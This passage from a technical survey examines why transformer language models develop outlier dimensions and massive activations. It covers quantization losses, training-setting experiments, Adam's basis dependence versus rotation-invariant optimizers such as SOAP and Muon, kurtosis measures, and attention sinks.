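The loss doesn't grow with size; if anything, it shrinks. The 52-billion-parameter model shows a small gain, but with one fewer correct answer on the 100-question task, it would show a tiny loss. The paper gives this model's loss as 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, but the individual task scores support the small gain. On three of the tasks, the model lost nothing, while OPT-66B had lost 42% in the 2022 tests.

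In a separate test, they stored only the weights in 4 bits. The largest model's average fell by 3.6 points, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score on LAMBADA dropped from 70.8 to 46.1. The recipe therefore doesn't make models robust to every kind of quantization. The activations stayed in higher precision, so this test provides little evidence about activation outliers.

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions depend on the optimization conditions during training and are not an inherent product of scale. The latter claim is well supported, because their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters had no outlier dimensions under the 2022 criterion, even though both are above the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion. Shangwen Sun and colleagues cite this work for the claim that outliers become more pronounced as models scale, which is nearly the opposite of its finding.

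But size may matter when the training settings are less favorable. Quantization did little harm to the 410-million-parameter models in the early experiments, but it measurably harmed 6-billion-parameter models trained with some settings. The researchers didn't train a 52-billion-parameter model with the worst settings, so they couldn't tell whether quantization would have done more harm at that size.

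The four settings also don't fully explain why OPT lost so much from quantization. The worst 6-billion-parameter variant lost 1.73%, far less than the 42% lost by OPT-66B. Part of the gap could come from shorter training, because the loss from quantization grew as training went on and the variants stopped at 75,000 steps. The rest could come from OPT's size, a setting that the experiments held fixed, or both.

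### Massive activations in models with 7 billion parameters

Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on massive activations. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on web text, then repeated the training with one setting changed. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their configuration lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which totals 10 billion. One of these numbers is probably a misprint.

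The baseline's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, peaks at 0.0003 and gradually falls to a tenth of that. β₂ controls how long the size of past gradients continues to affect updates in AdamW, the training algorithm. The last column gives the magnitude of the largest activation.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
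| peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| learning rate held at its peak | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| no weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| β₂ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
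| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

All ten models have massive activations, but the largest value varies by a factor of more than eight, so model size alone can't determine how large the activations become.

Turning off weight decay more than triples the largest value and makes perplexity slightly worse. Weight decay probably limits the values by shrinking the large weights that produce them. Further growth brings little benefit because RMSNorm scales a row's dominant value to about 64 whether it starts at 3,818 or 12,275, so the next block receives nearly the same input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues likewise argue that growth beyond a certain point adds little to attention sinks.

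By contrast, training on twice as many tokens cuts the largest massive activation by about half. Perplexity improves, and attention sinks become more widespread, as shown by a higher sink ratio.

Better perplexity goes with larger massive activations in the learning-rate series, but not consistently once the other runs are included. In that series, the two lowest rates give the worst perplexities and the smallest values, and the two best perplexities come with the largest values. But the model trained on 200 billion tokens has the best perplexity of all, 9.5, and its largest value is almost the same as that of the model with a β₂ of 0.999, which has a perplexity of 10.7.

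Across the ten models, the sink ratio follows perplexity more closely than the largest value does, with a rank correlation of about −0.74 compared with −0.31. A correlation of −1 would mean that the measure rose with every improvement in perplexity. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the sink ratio a robust proxy for healthy optimization. However, they count holding the learning rate at its peak as a favorable setting because it raised the sink ratio, even though it worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. Each setting also has only one reported result, so it's hard to know how much of the smaller differences is chance.

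### Does falling perplexity cause outliers?

Dettmers and colleagues suggested in 2022 that outlier dimensions spread as perplexity falls, and that model size matters mainly because larger models predict text better. This idea doesn't extend to the size of massive activations, because among the 7-billion-parameter runs, the model with the lowest perplexity has one of the smallest maximum values. The runs can't test the original claim directly, since they measured massive activations and not outlier dimensions.

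The Cohere experiments come closer to testing the original idea. With a weight decay of 0.01, the fp16 and bf16 models with clipping had average scores of 64.9 and 65.4 before quantization. These are task scores, not perplexities, but two models of the same design with such similar scores probably predict text about equally well. At the lower cut-off of 4.2, the slightly lower-scoring fp16 model had six outlier dimensions and the bf16 model had none.

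The 52-billion-parameter model is a stronger counterexample because it had the highest average score in the study, 77.3, but no outlier dimensions under the 2022 criterion. Good prediction is therefore not enough to produce outlier dimensions. Perplexity and outlier dimensions could still change together among models trained with the same recipe, as they roughly did in the 2022 survey.

### When the large values appear during training

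Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can show when the outliers develop. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied nine of these models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten text sequences through at least 37 checkpoints of each model and divided the largest activation in each layer by the median magnitude.

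The models had no massive activations before training. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest model doesn't meet the usual definition because its largest value is below 100, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues included it because one value clearly stood out from the rest.

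The ratio rises steeply up to about 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6 billion. Between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, size increases more than eightfold but the ratio increases by only 36%. The Pythia models therefore show no sudden appearance of massive activations near 6.7 billion parameters. They are a better test of size than a mixture of model families, but they don't isolate it completely if their training settings also vary. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models, and the 7-billion-parameter runs show that changing the learning rate alone can change the largest value.

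The timing depends on the layer. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. In the middle layers, it rises quickly at first and then more slowly until training ends. In the 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio peaks early in layers 1 to 3 and 16, and keeps rising in layers 4 to 15. The contrast is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

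Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe both patterns with one formula. At training step $t$, the ratio is

$$f(t) = A e^{-\lambda x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0.$$

The logarithm produces the fast early rise, and the exponential eventually pulls the ratio back toward $K$. The constants $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift time, and $A$ sets the height of the curve. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where

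$$\lambda x \log x = 1.$$

A small $\lambda$ moves the peak to a larger $x$, which can lie beyond the end of training. The layer then appears to keep rising.

The formula explains 98.4% of the variation over time on average when fitted separately to each of 188 layers. The fit is good, but a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves, and it doesn't explain why the ratios change. The fitted $\lambda$ is always positive, so the formula predicts that the ratio in every layer eventually peaks and declines. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that the ratios in the middle layers would keep rising if training continued.

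The study also claims that a model's design can predict the five constants. The best method explained 85% of the variation in $K$, but under 6% in $\gamma$, which largely determines when a peak occurs. The researchers tested the predictions on 20% of the layers, apparently chosen without keeping each model's layers together. If so, the method was fitted to other layers from the same models, and it could be less accurate on a new model.

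Longer training raised the ratio in the middle layers of Pythia but halved the largest value in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the ratio can rise when the median falls, even if the largest value stays the same. The Llama-style result also compares two completed training runs, not two checkpoints from the same run.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that the growth of outliers doesn't have to be steady. They trained models with about 130 million parameters and larger ones, and measured how unequal the dimensions of the residual stream were. For each dimension $j$, they calculated the root-mean-square $s_j$ of its values over all tokens, and then the kurtosis

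$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 when all $d$ dimensions are equally large and $d$ when only one dimension is nonzero. It grew during training even in the small models, and could later fall.

Kurtosis doesn't separate outlier dimensions from massive activations. A dimension with one value of 2,500 among 512 tokens and values close to zero elsewhere has a root-mean-square of about 110, so it would affect kurtosis much as a dimension with a value of 110 at every token would.

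The clearest evidence about when outlier dimensions form comes from BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues saved their BERT-medium model every 2,000 steps and tracked its LayerNorm scaling factors and biases. The outlier weights began to separate from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the training loss and perplexity began to fall. This is consistent with a link between outlier dimensions and learning to predict text, but one training run can't show which causes the other, or whether a third change causes both.

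Puccetti and colleagues tracked a BERT-base model over 2 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they removed the model's two main outlier dimensions and measured how much its accuracy on a sentence-pair task fell. One dimension became important early in training and the other only later. After about 1 million steps, the accuracy lost by removing both slowly shrank, so a model's dependence on its outlier dimensions doesn't always increase with training.

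Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions in the last layer of a larger model, Pythia-12B, gradually specialized in predicting common tokens during training. They couldn't observe this in OLMo2-13B, because at the first public checkpoint its outlier dimensions already behaved as they do in the finished model.

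## Why the outliers line up with single coordinates

In a massive activation, a token's vector becomes very long, and nearly all of that length falls on one or two coordinates. Shangwen Sun and colleagues analyzed an early feed-forward block that amplifies one input direction, which explains the length fairly well. It doesn't explain the alignment with coordinates, because the amplified output could point in any direction. The output falls on a few coordinates because the block's output weights are large only for those dimensions, but that doesn't explain why training produces such weights. Outlier dimensions also raise the question of why large values concentrate on single coordinates.

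A vector of length 2,916 in 4,096 dimensions could have one value of 2,916 and zeros elsewhere, or 4,096 values of about 46. RMSNorm would rescale both to length 64, and the next block could use either equally well. Only the first contains a massive activation, because in the second the largest value equals the median.

### The network computes the same thing in rotated axes

Let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix that changes directions but not lengths and that its transpose $R^\top$ undoes. Suppose we replace every row $h$ of the residual stream with $Rh$. RMSNorm without gains depends only on length, so

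$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

Now suppose we replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$. The block then computes $WR^\top R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$, so its queries, keys and unit values stay the same. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, the block adds $RF$ instead of $F$. The new total is $Rh + RF = R(h + F)$, which is the old total rotated, so the same argument applies to the next block. If we also rotate the token embeddings and undo the rotation at the output, the model makes identical predictions with different numbers in its residual stream.

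The units inside a feed-forward block don't have this freedom. SiLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units would change the result. The architecture therefore creates special axes for those units, but not for the residual stream.

Normalization complicates this slightly. In a finished model, the next weight matrix can absorb RMSNorm's gains, but during training each gain is a separate parameter tied to one coordinate. LayerNorm also singles out a direction by subtracting the mean, which removes the vector's component along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1). But the diagonal is at the same angle to every axis, and any rotation that leaves it in place still leaves the function unchanged, so mean subtraction can't explain why a large value falls on one coordinate.

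He and colleagues derive an identity that helps separate the two questions. Take a table of residual-stream values with $n$ rows $x_\alpha$ and $d$ columns $c_i$, rescaled so that the average squared value is 1. If $K$ is their kurtosis, the measure from the previous section that runs from 1 to $d$, then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \ne j}(c_i \cdot c_j)^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2.$$

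The right side is large when a few rows are much longer than the rest or when many rows point the same way. Rotation preserves the dot products between rows, so it leaves the right side unchanged and affects only how the total divides between the two terms on the left. If all rows point in one direction, $K$ equals $d$ when that direction is a coordinate axis and is about 3 when it is random.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis, above 1,000, in the layer whose rows were most alike. They add that this link between kurtosis and row similarity depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

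### Gradient descent keeps the symmetry and Adam breaks it

Plain gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ by subtracting a multiple $\eta$ of the gradient $g$. If we rotate the weights by a matrix $Q$, the gradient rotates with them, and the step gives

$$Q\theta - \eta\,Qg = Q(\theta - \eta g).$$

Two training runs that start as rotated versions of each other therefore stay that way at every step. This also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and for SGD with momentum, which adds up past gradients.

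Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. AdamW is a version with a different form of weight decay. Leaving that out, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where every operation applies to each coordinate separately and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. On the first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights by about $\eta$. If we describe the same weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.0 and 7.1, and Adam again moves both coordinates by $\eta$. In the original axes, this is a step of $1.41\eta$ in the first weight and zero in the second. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the loss and the starting point are the same.

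Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to the squaring, since squaring each coordinate and then rotating doesn't give the same result as rotating first. Singh also tested this in transformers, where the query and key matrices within a head can be rotated together without changing what the head computes, because attention scores depend only on their product. Copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation were indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

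Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but it works the same way if we reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, so it doesn't favor any one axis in advance. Chance differences in the starting weights or the data probably determine which coordinates become outliers. This would fit the BERT-base copies whose outliers are in different positions.

The symmetry argument doesn't show that Adam causes outliers, because an optimizer's updates could depend on the choice of axes without pushing large values onto any of them. Experiments are needed to test whether Adam causes outliers.

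### Testing for special axes with kurtosis

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

To avoid relying on a cut-off, they treated the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample and computed its kurtosis,

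$$\kappa(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the coordinates. They then averaged the result over many tokens. He and colleagues' version combines the tokens first, so numbers from the two are not comparable.

The reference value is 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Drawing every coordinate from a bell curve and rescaling the vector gives a random direction. If the model represents each feature by a random direction, a token's vector is a sum of such vectors, so its coordinates also follow a bell curve. A kurtosis above 3 therefore indicates special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out.

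In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, as expected if the large values line up with the axes.

The first experiment tested whether LayerNorm makes the outliers line up with single coordinates. It replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, so the operation works the same way however the axes are rotated. The model performed as well as before, and the kurtosis of its activations was similar or higher.

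Another possible cause was limited numerical precision. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed the loss by less than it varies between models trained from different random starting points. To test whether precision mattered during training, researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, one with the same rotation everywhere and one with a different rotation for each read and write.

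Both models performed about as well as the original, and kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, however, the vectors still had the usual extreme values when rotated back into the blocks' axes. With separate rotations, only small traces of the effect remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers line up with the axes in which the blocks' weights are written, and most of the effect requires many blocks to share those axes.

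This is good evidence against the precision explanation, and it is what we would expect if Adam were the cause, since Adam rescales the gradient for each weight separately. But Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam by ruling out other explanations, and they never tried a different optimizer. They called their conclusion provisional and said that a mechanism they hadn't identified might be responsible.

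### Training without Adam's usual rescaling

The most direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. One such comparison trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. With Adam, clear outlier dimensions formed and excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100, while with SGD and momentum it stayed near zero throughout training. The SGD model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so its lack of outliers can't simply be due to having learned less or trained for fewer steps.

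Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also designed an optimizer, OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. OrthoAdam therefore keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along the rotated axes instead of the model's own.

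In the table, "modified" attention uses a softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1. A single gain means one learned scale for the whole vector. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others.

| Optimizer | Attention | Gains | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | single | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | modified | single | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
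| SGD with momentum | modified | single | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | modified | single | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | single | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one per dimension | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |

RMSProp divides by the running size of the gradient but doesn't average the gradient itself, and it still produces outliers, so the rescaling is enough to cause them. SGD with momentum gives the best perplexity in the table and a kurtosis close to 3, but it needs much more training. OrthoAdam removes the outliers with as many training steps as Adam uses, and reaches almost the same perplexity.

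The row with one gain per dimension suggests that Adam may not be the only cause. Elhage and colleagues still saw outliers after removing these gains from a model trained with Adam, while Kaul and colleagues found that keeping them brings outliers back in a model trained with OrthoAdam. Both results make sense if either Adam's rescaling or the separate gains can align the large values with the axes. Elhage and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that outliers can occur without LayerNorm, but it doesn't rule out a role for normalization.

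The last row shows that attention matters too. In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately at the first token, where massive activations usually occur, and at later tokens, where kurtosis mainly reflects outlier dimensions. Both models below have about 130 million parameters and a single gain.

| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2 design, first token | Llama 2 design, later tokens |
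|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam, modified | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, modified | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, changing the optimizer to OrthoAdam mostly affects activations at later tokens, while changing attention mostly affects those at the first. In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam has no effect at any token unless attention changes as well, so Kaul and colleagues go too far for that design when they conclude that outlier activations and attention to the first token are unrelated problems.

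The rotation argument also makes this result puzzling. Softmax attention works the same way however the residual stream is rotated, so it can amplify a preference for certain axes but can't create one. Some preference must therefore remain under OrthoAdam when the model uses ordinary attention, and the experiments don't show where it comes from.

Kaul and colleagues' larger models show the difference between spreading out a vector and shortening it. In the 350-million-parameter GPT-2, the two changes together lowered kurtosis at later tokens from 161.8 to 3.1 and the largest value from about 3,800 to 333. If the model has the usual 1,024 dimensions and 333 is the largest value in a typical row, a row of normally distributed values would be about 3,100 long. The original rows must have been at least about 3,800 long, because they contained a single value that large. On this rough estimate,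 much of the length remained but was spread over all the coordinates.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with kurtosis at the first token falling from 1,656.5 to 3.1. Removing the outliers did not worsen this model's perplexity, which was 13.3 instead of 13.4.

### Changing the optimizer, the block, or both

He and colleagues tested optimizers that rescale gradients along directions learned during training. One, SOAP, finds the main directions of each weight matrix's gradients, applies Adam's rescaling along them, and rotates the result back. They also tested a rotated version of AdaFactor, which normally rescales each coordinate separately. In 130-million-parameter models without learned gains, both rotated optimizers produced much lower kurtosis than their unrotated versions.

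They also designed an *Outlier Protected block*, which removes the normalization before attention and feed-forward blocks and multiplies each block's output by a factor below 1. Because training becomes unstable without normalization, it usually normalizes the queries and keys instead. The models in the table all have 125 million parameters and were trained with the same learning rate. The kurtosis values use He and colleagues' version of the measure.

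| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change removes most of the outliers without making the model predict worse. Adam therefore doesn't produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and coordinate-wise rescaling. This explanation is consistent with Kaul and colleagues' results with gains.

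Raising $\epsilon$ also weakens Adam's rescaling by degrees. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. Increasing it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered kurtosis in the 125-million-parameter pre-norm model from 61.4 to 43.6 and slightly improved perplexity. With 7 billion parameters, the increase brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

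The 7-billion-parameter experiment is especially relevant to the claimed threshold at 6.7 billion parameters. After training on 6 billion tokens with AdamW, the pre-norm model had an average kurtosis above 600, while the Outlier Protected model stayed below 10 with nearly the same loss. This was very little training for a model of this size, but extreme outliers still formed in the pre-norm version.

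### Results with Muon

SOAP and similar optimizers need much more memory than Adam. Muon needs less memory than they do and also respects the rotation symmetry. The matrix of averaged gradients can be factored as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains their sizes. Muon uses an approximation of $UV^\top$ as the update, which makes the update equally large in every direction that $G$ contains. If we rotate $G$, the update rotates with it.

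In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Models trained with Muon usually still use Adam for the token embeddings, so they tested both optimizers on the embeddings. Their full recipe keeps Adam there but uses a single gain in each normalization step and adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread large values over many dimensions. The score is an average over ten benchmarks.

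| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, including embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 | 41.0 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 |

Muon alone lowers excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Adam for the embeddings seems to be enough to keep most of the outliers, and some remain even when the embeddings use another optimizer. Models trained with two partial versions of the recipe had excess kurtosis of 67 and 703, so reaching zero requires all the changes. Park and colleagues trained a model with the full recipe on 1 trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers. The recipe made training about 2% slower and did not prevent attention sinks from forming.

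Several developers now use Muon for large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2's developers used a variant. Park and colleagues' results don't imply that these models lack outliers, because Muon is normally paired with Adam for embeddings and for parameters that aren't matrices. In arb8020's survey, GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of GLM-4.5, had many outliers under the 2022 criterion, although that criterion is hard to interpret for newer models.

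Other comparisons are less consistent. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using up to six optimizers. At the last layer, Muon gave the lowest ratio of the largest value to the median, but Shampoo gave the highest, even though Singh's analysis shows that Shampoo also respects the rotation symmetry. The Shampoo result appears to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that Shampoo-like rotations reduce outliers.

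The conflict may be partly due to which layers Vlassis et al. measured. He et al. found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the last layers, where the values seem to depend more on the prediction task. Differences in normalization could also contribute. Either way, an optimizer that respects the symmetry doesn't guarantee a low ratio in a complete model.

Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning has little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two.

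### What a special axis implies

In a privileged basis, an axis need not stand for something a person would recognize, such as a topic or a part of speech. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models predicted text just as well without a privileged basis in the residual stream. A large value in one coordinate may therefore reflect how the optimizer handled that coordinate rather than a concept the model needed to store there.

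Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier dimensions don't correspond to any meaningful feature, because the same dimensions are large for every input. But a constant value can still affect the model's output, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do, and other studies found that some outlier dimensions vary with how common a token is. Kurtosis can't determine whether a dimension carries information, which is a separate question from why it lies along an axis.

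A direction can also be meaningful without being an axis. In a 2026 blog post, Guda measured the residual stream relative to the direction of the token that the model was about to predict. After removing that direction, Guda scrambled the remaining directions that varied most between prompts, and the first generated token changed for 64% of prompts. When Guda scrambled random directions instead, the text took about 23 tokens on average to change. Scrambling probably changes the high-variation directions more, so the comparison doesn't isolate their function. But the experiment does test how directions affect the output, which a statistical difference between axes can't show.

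The 12-million-parameter model shows that a privileged basis doesn't require a large network. Kurtosis can still rise with model size, because when one coordinate dominates a vector, kurtosis roughly equals the number of dimensions, and larger models usually have more dimensions. In Kaul and colleagues' Adam-trained GPT-2 models, kurtosis at later tokens rose from 78 with 60 million parameters to 352 with 1.4 billion. Wider vectors alone could explain part of that increase, even if the large values were no more concentrated on single axes.

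## What the outliers do for the model, tested by changing the architecture

The optimizer helps explain why large values fall on single coordinates, but not whether the model uses them. Setting them to zero in a trained model can't fully answer this, because the rest of the network has already adapted to them. Researchers can learn more by training a model with a different architecture that either provides another way to perform the outliers' supposed function or makes outliers hard to produce. If the outliers disappear and the model predicts text as well as before, either the new component has taken over their function or the outliers had no function.

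### Heads that cannot do nothing

Most explanations go back to Xiao and colleagues, who found that models depend on the first few tokens and used this to run them on endless text. Their method, StreamingLLM, caches the keys and values of the first four tokens and the most recent ones, and discards everything in between. It also numbers positions within the cache instead of the original text, so the numbers never exceed those the model saw in training. Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models stayed stable over 4 million tokens this way. The model can't use the discarded text, so the method lets it run longer without increasing how much text it can draw on at once.

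On long books, Llama-2-7B did better with several initial tokens in the cache than with one. Its perplexity was 3,360 with none, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the model used several sinks because its training texts didn't all start with the same token. To test this, they trained three models with 160 million parameters each. One was standard, one started every text with the same learned token, and one had a "zero sink", which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, as if there were an extra token whose key and value were all zeros. The table gives each model's perplexity by the number of initial tokens kept, with 1,024 tokens in the cache in total.

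| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

With the learned token, one sink is enough, but the model depends on it much more heavily. Removing the initial tokens raises perplexity by about half in the standard model and almost seventyfold in the model with the learned token.

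In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort connected this behavior to outliers. They argued that some heads learn a "no-op", leaving the residual stream unchanged. A head can do this by putting its attention on a token with a very small value vector, but the softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero. If there are 99 other tokens with equal scores, the sink's score must be 9.2 higher than theirs to reduce their total weight to 1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2.3. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which produces outliers elsewhere in the network.

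"Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing" tested two remedies, *clipped softmax* and *gated attention*. Clipped softmax slightly stretches the range of the attention weights and cuts them off at zero, so a head can give a token exactly zero weight without extreme scores. Gated attention multiplies the head's output by a number that can be close to zero. Both methods greatly reduced outliers in BERT, OPT and vision transformers, with similar or sometimes better task performance.

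### Explanations of what a sink does

Later explanations emphasize different parts of the same calculation. Suppose token $i$ gives weight $a_i$ to a sink with value vector $v_0$, and let $\bar{o}_i$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is

$$o_i = a_i v_0 + (1-a_i)\,\bar{o}_i.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to attention output, $a_i v_0$, from the rest and found it nearly identical for every token receiving it. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to add a constant, or *implicit bias*, to the output.

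Shangwen Sun and colleagues focus on $1-a_i$, the share of attention that token $i$ leaves for tokens other than the sink. If the sink's value vector $v_0$ is small, a head that gives 95% of its weight to the sink reduces its output to about 5% of what it would otherwise be. The sink then works as an *implicit gate* that scales the head's output separately for each token.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues argue that this gate protects tokens from excessive mixing. Each attention block adds an average of other tokens' values to a token's vector, and after many layers the vectors could become hard to tell apart. When they altered a token in the input to Gemma 7B, the other tokens' representations changed much more without the BOS token, which normally serves as the sink. They also describe a head in the first layer that seems to respond only when the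 previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

The Gemma result is hard to interpret on its own. Gemma models are designed for input that starts with a BOS token, and the later Gemma-2-9B predicts text far worse without one. The extra sensitivity could come from lost protection, unfamiliar input, or both.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

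These accounts overlap, because reducing $1-a_i$ both closes a gate and reduces mixing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a sink is an empty position or stores information that the model collects later. The first token is poorly suited to storing information, because it can attend only to itself and so can't gather anything from the text that follows. Punctuation is better suited. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), punctuation sinks often gather context from earlier tokens, so they can't always serve only to absorb excess attention.

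*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* ties massive activations to compression, meaning that the representations in the middle layers vary in only a few directions. Suppose a table holds the representations of 100 tokens, one per row. The first row has a length of 2,916 because of its massive activations, and the other 99 each have a length of 32. The first row then contributes 98.8% of the table's total squared length, so the table looks almost one-dimensional. This could happen even if the other 99 rows varied as much as before, so this appearance alone doesn't show that the model has compressed their content.

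### Adding the bias explicitly

If massive activations exist to supply a constant, a model that has the constant as a parameter shouldn't develop them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by giving each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

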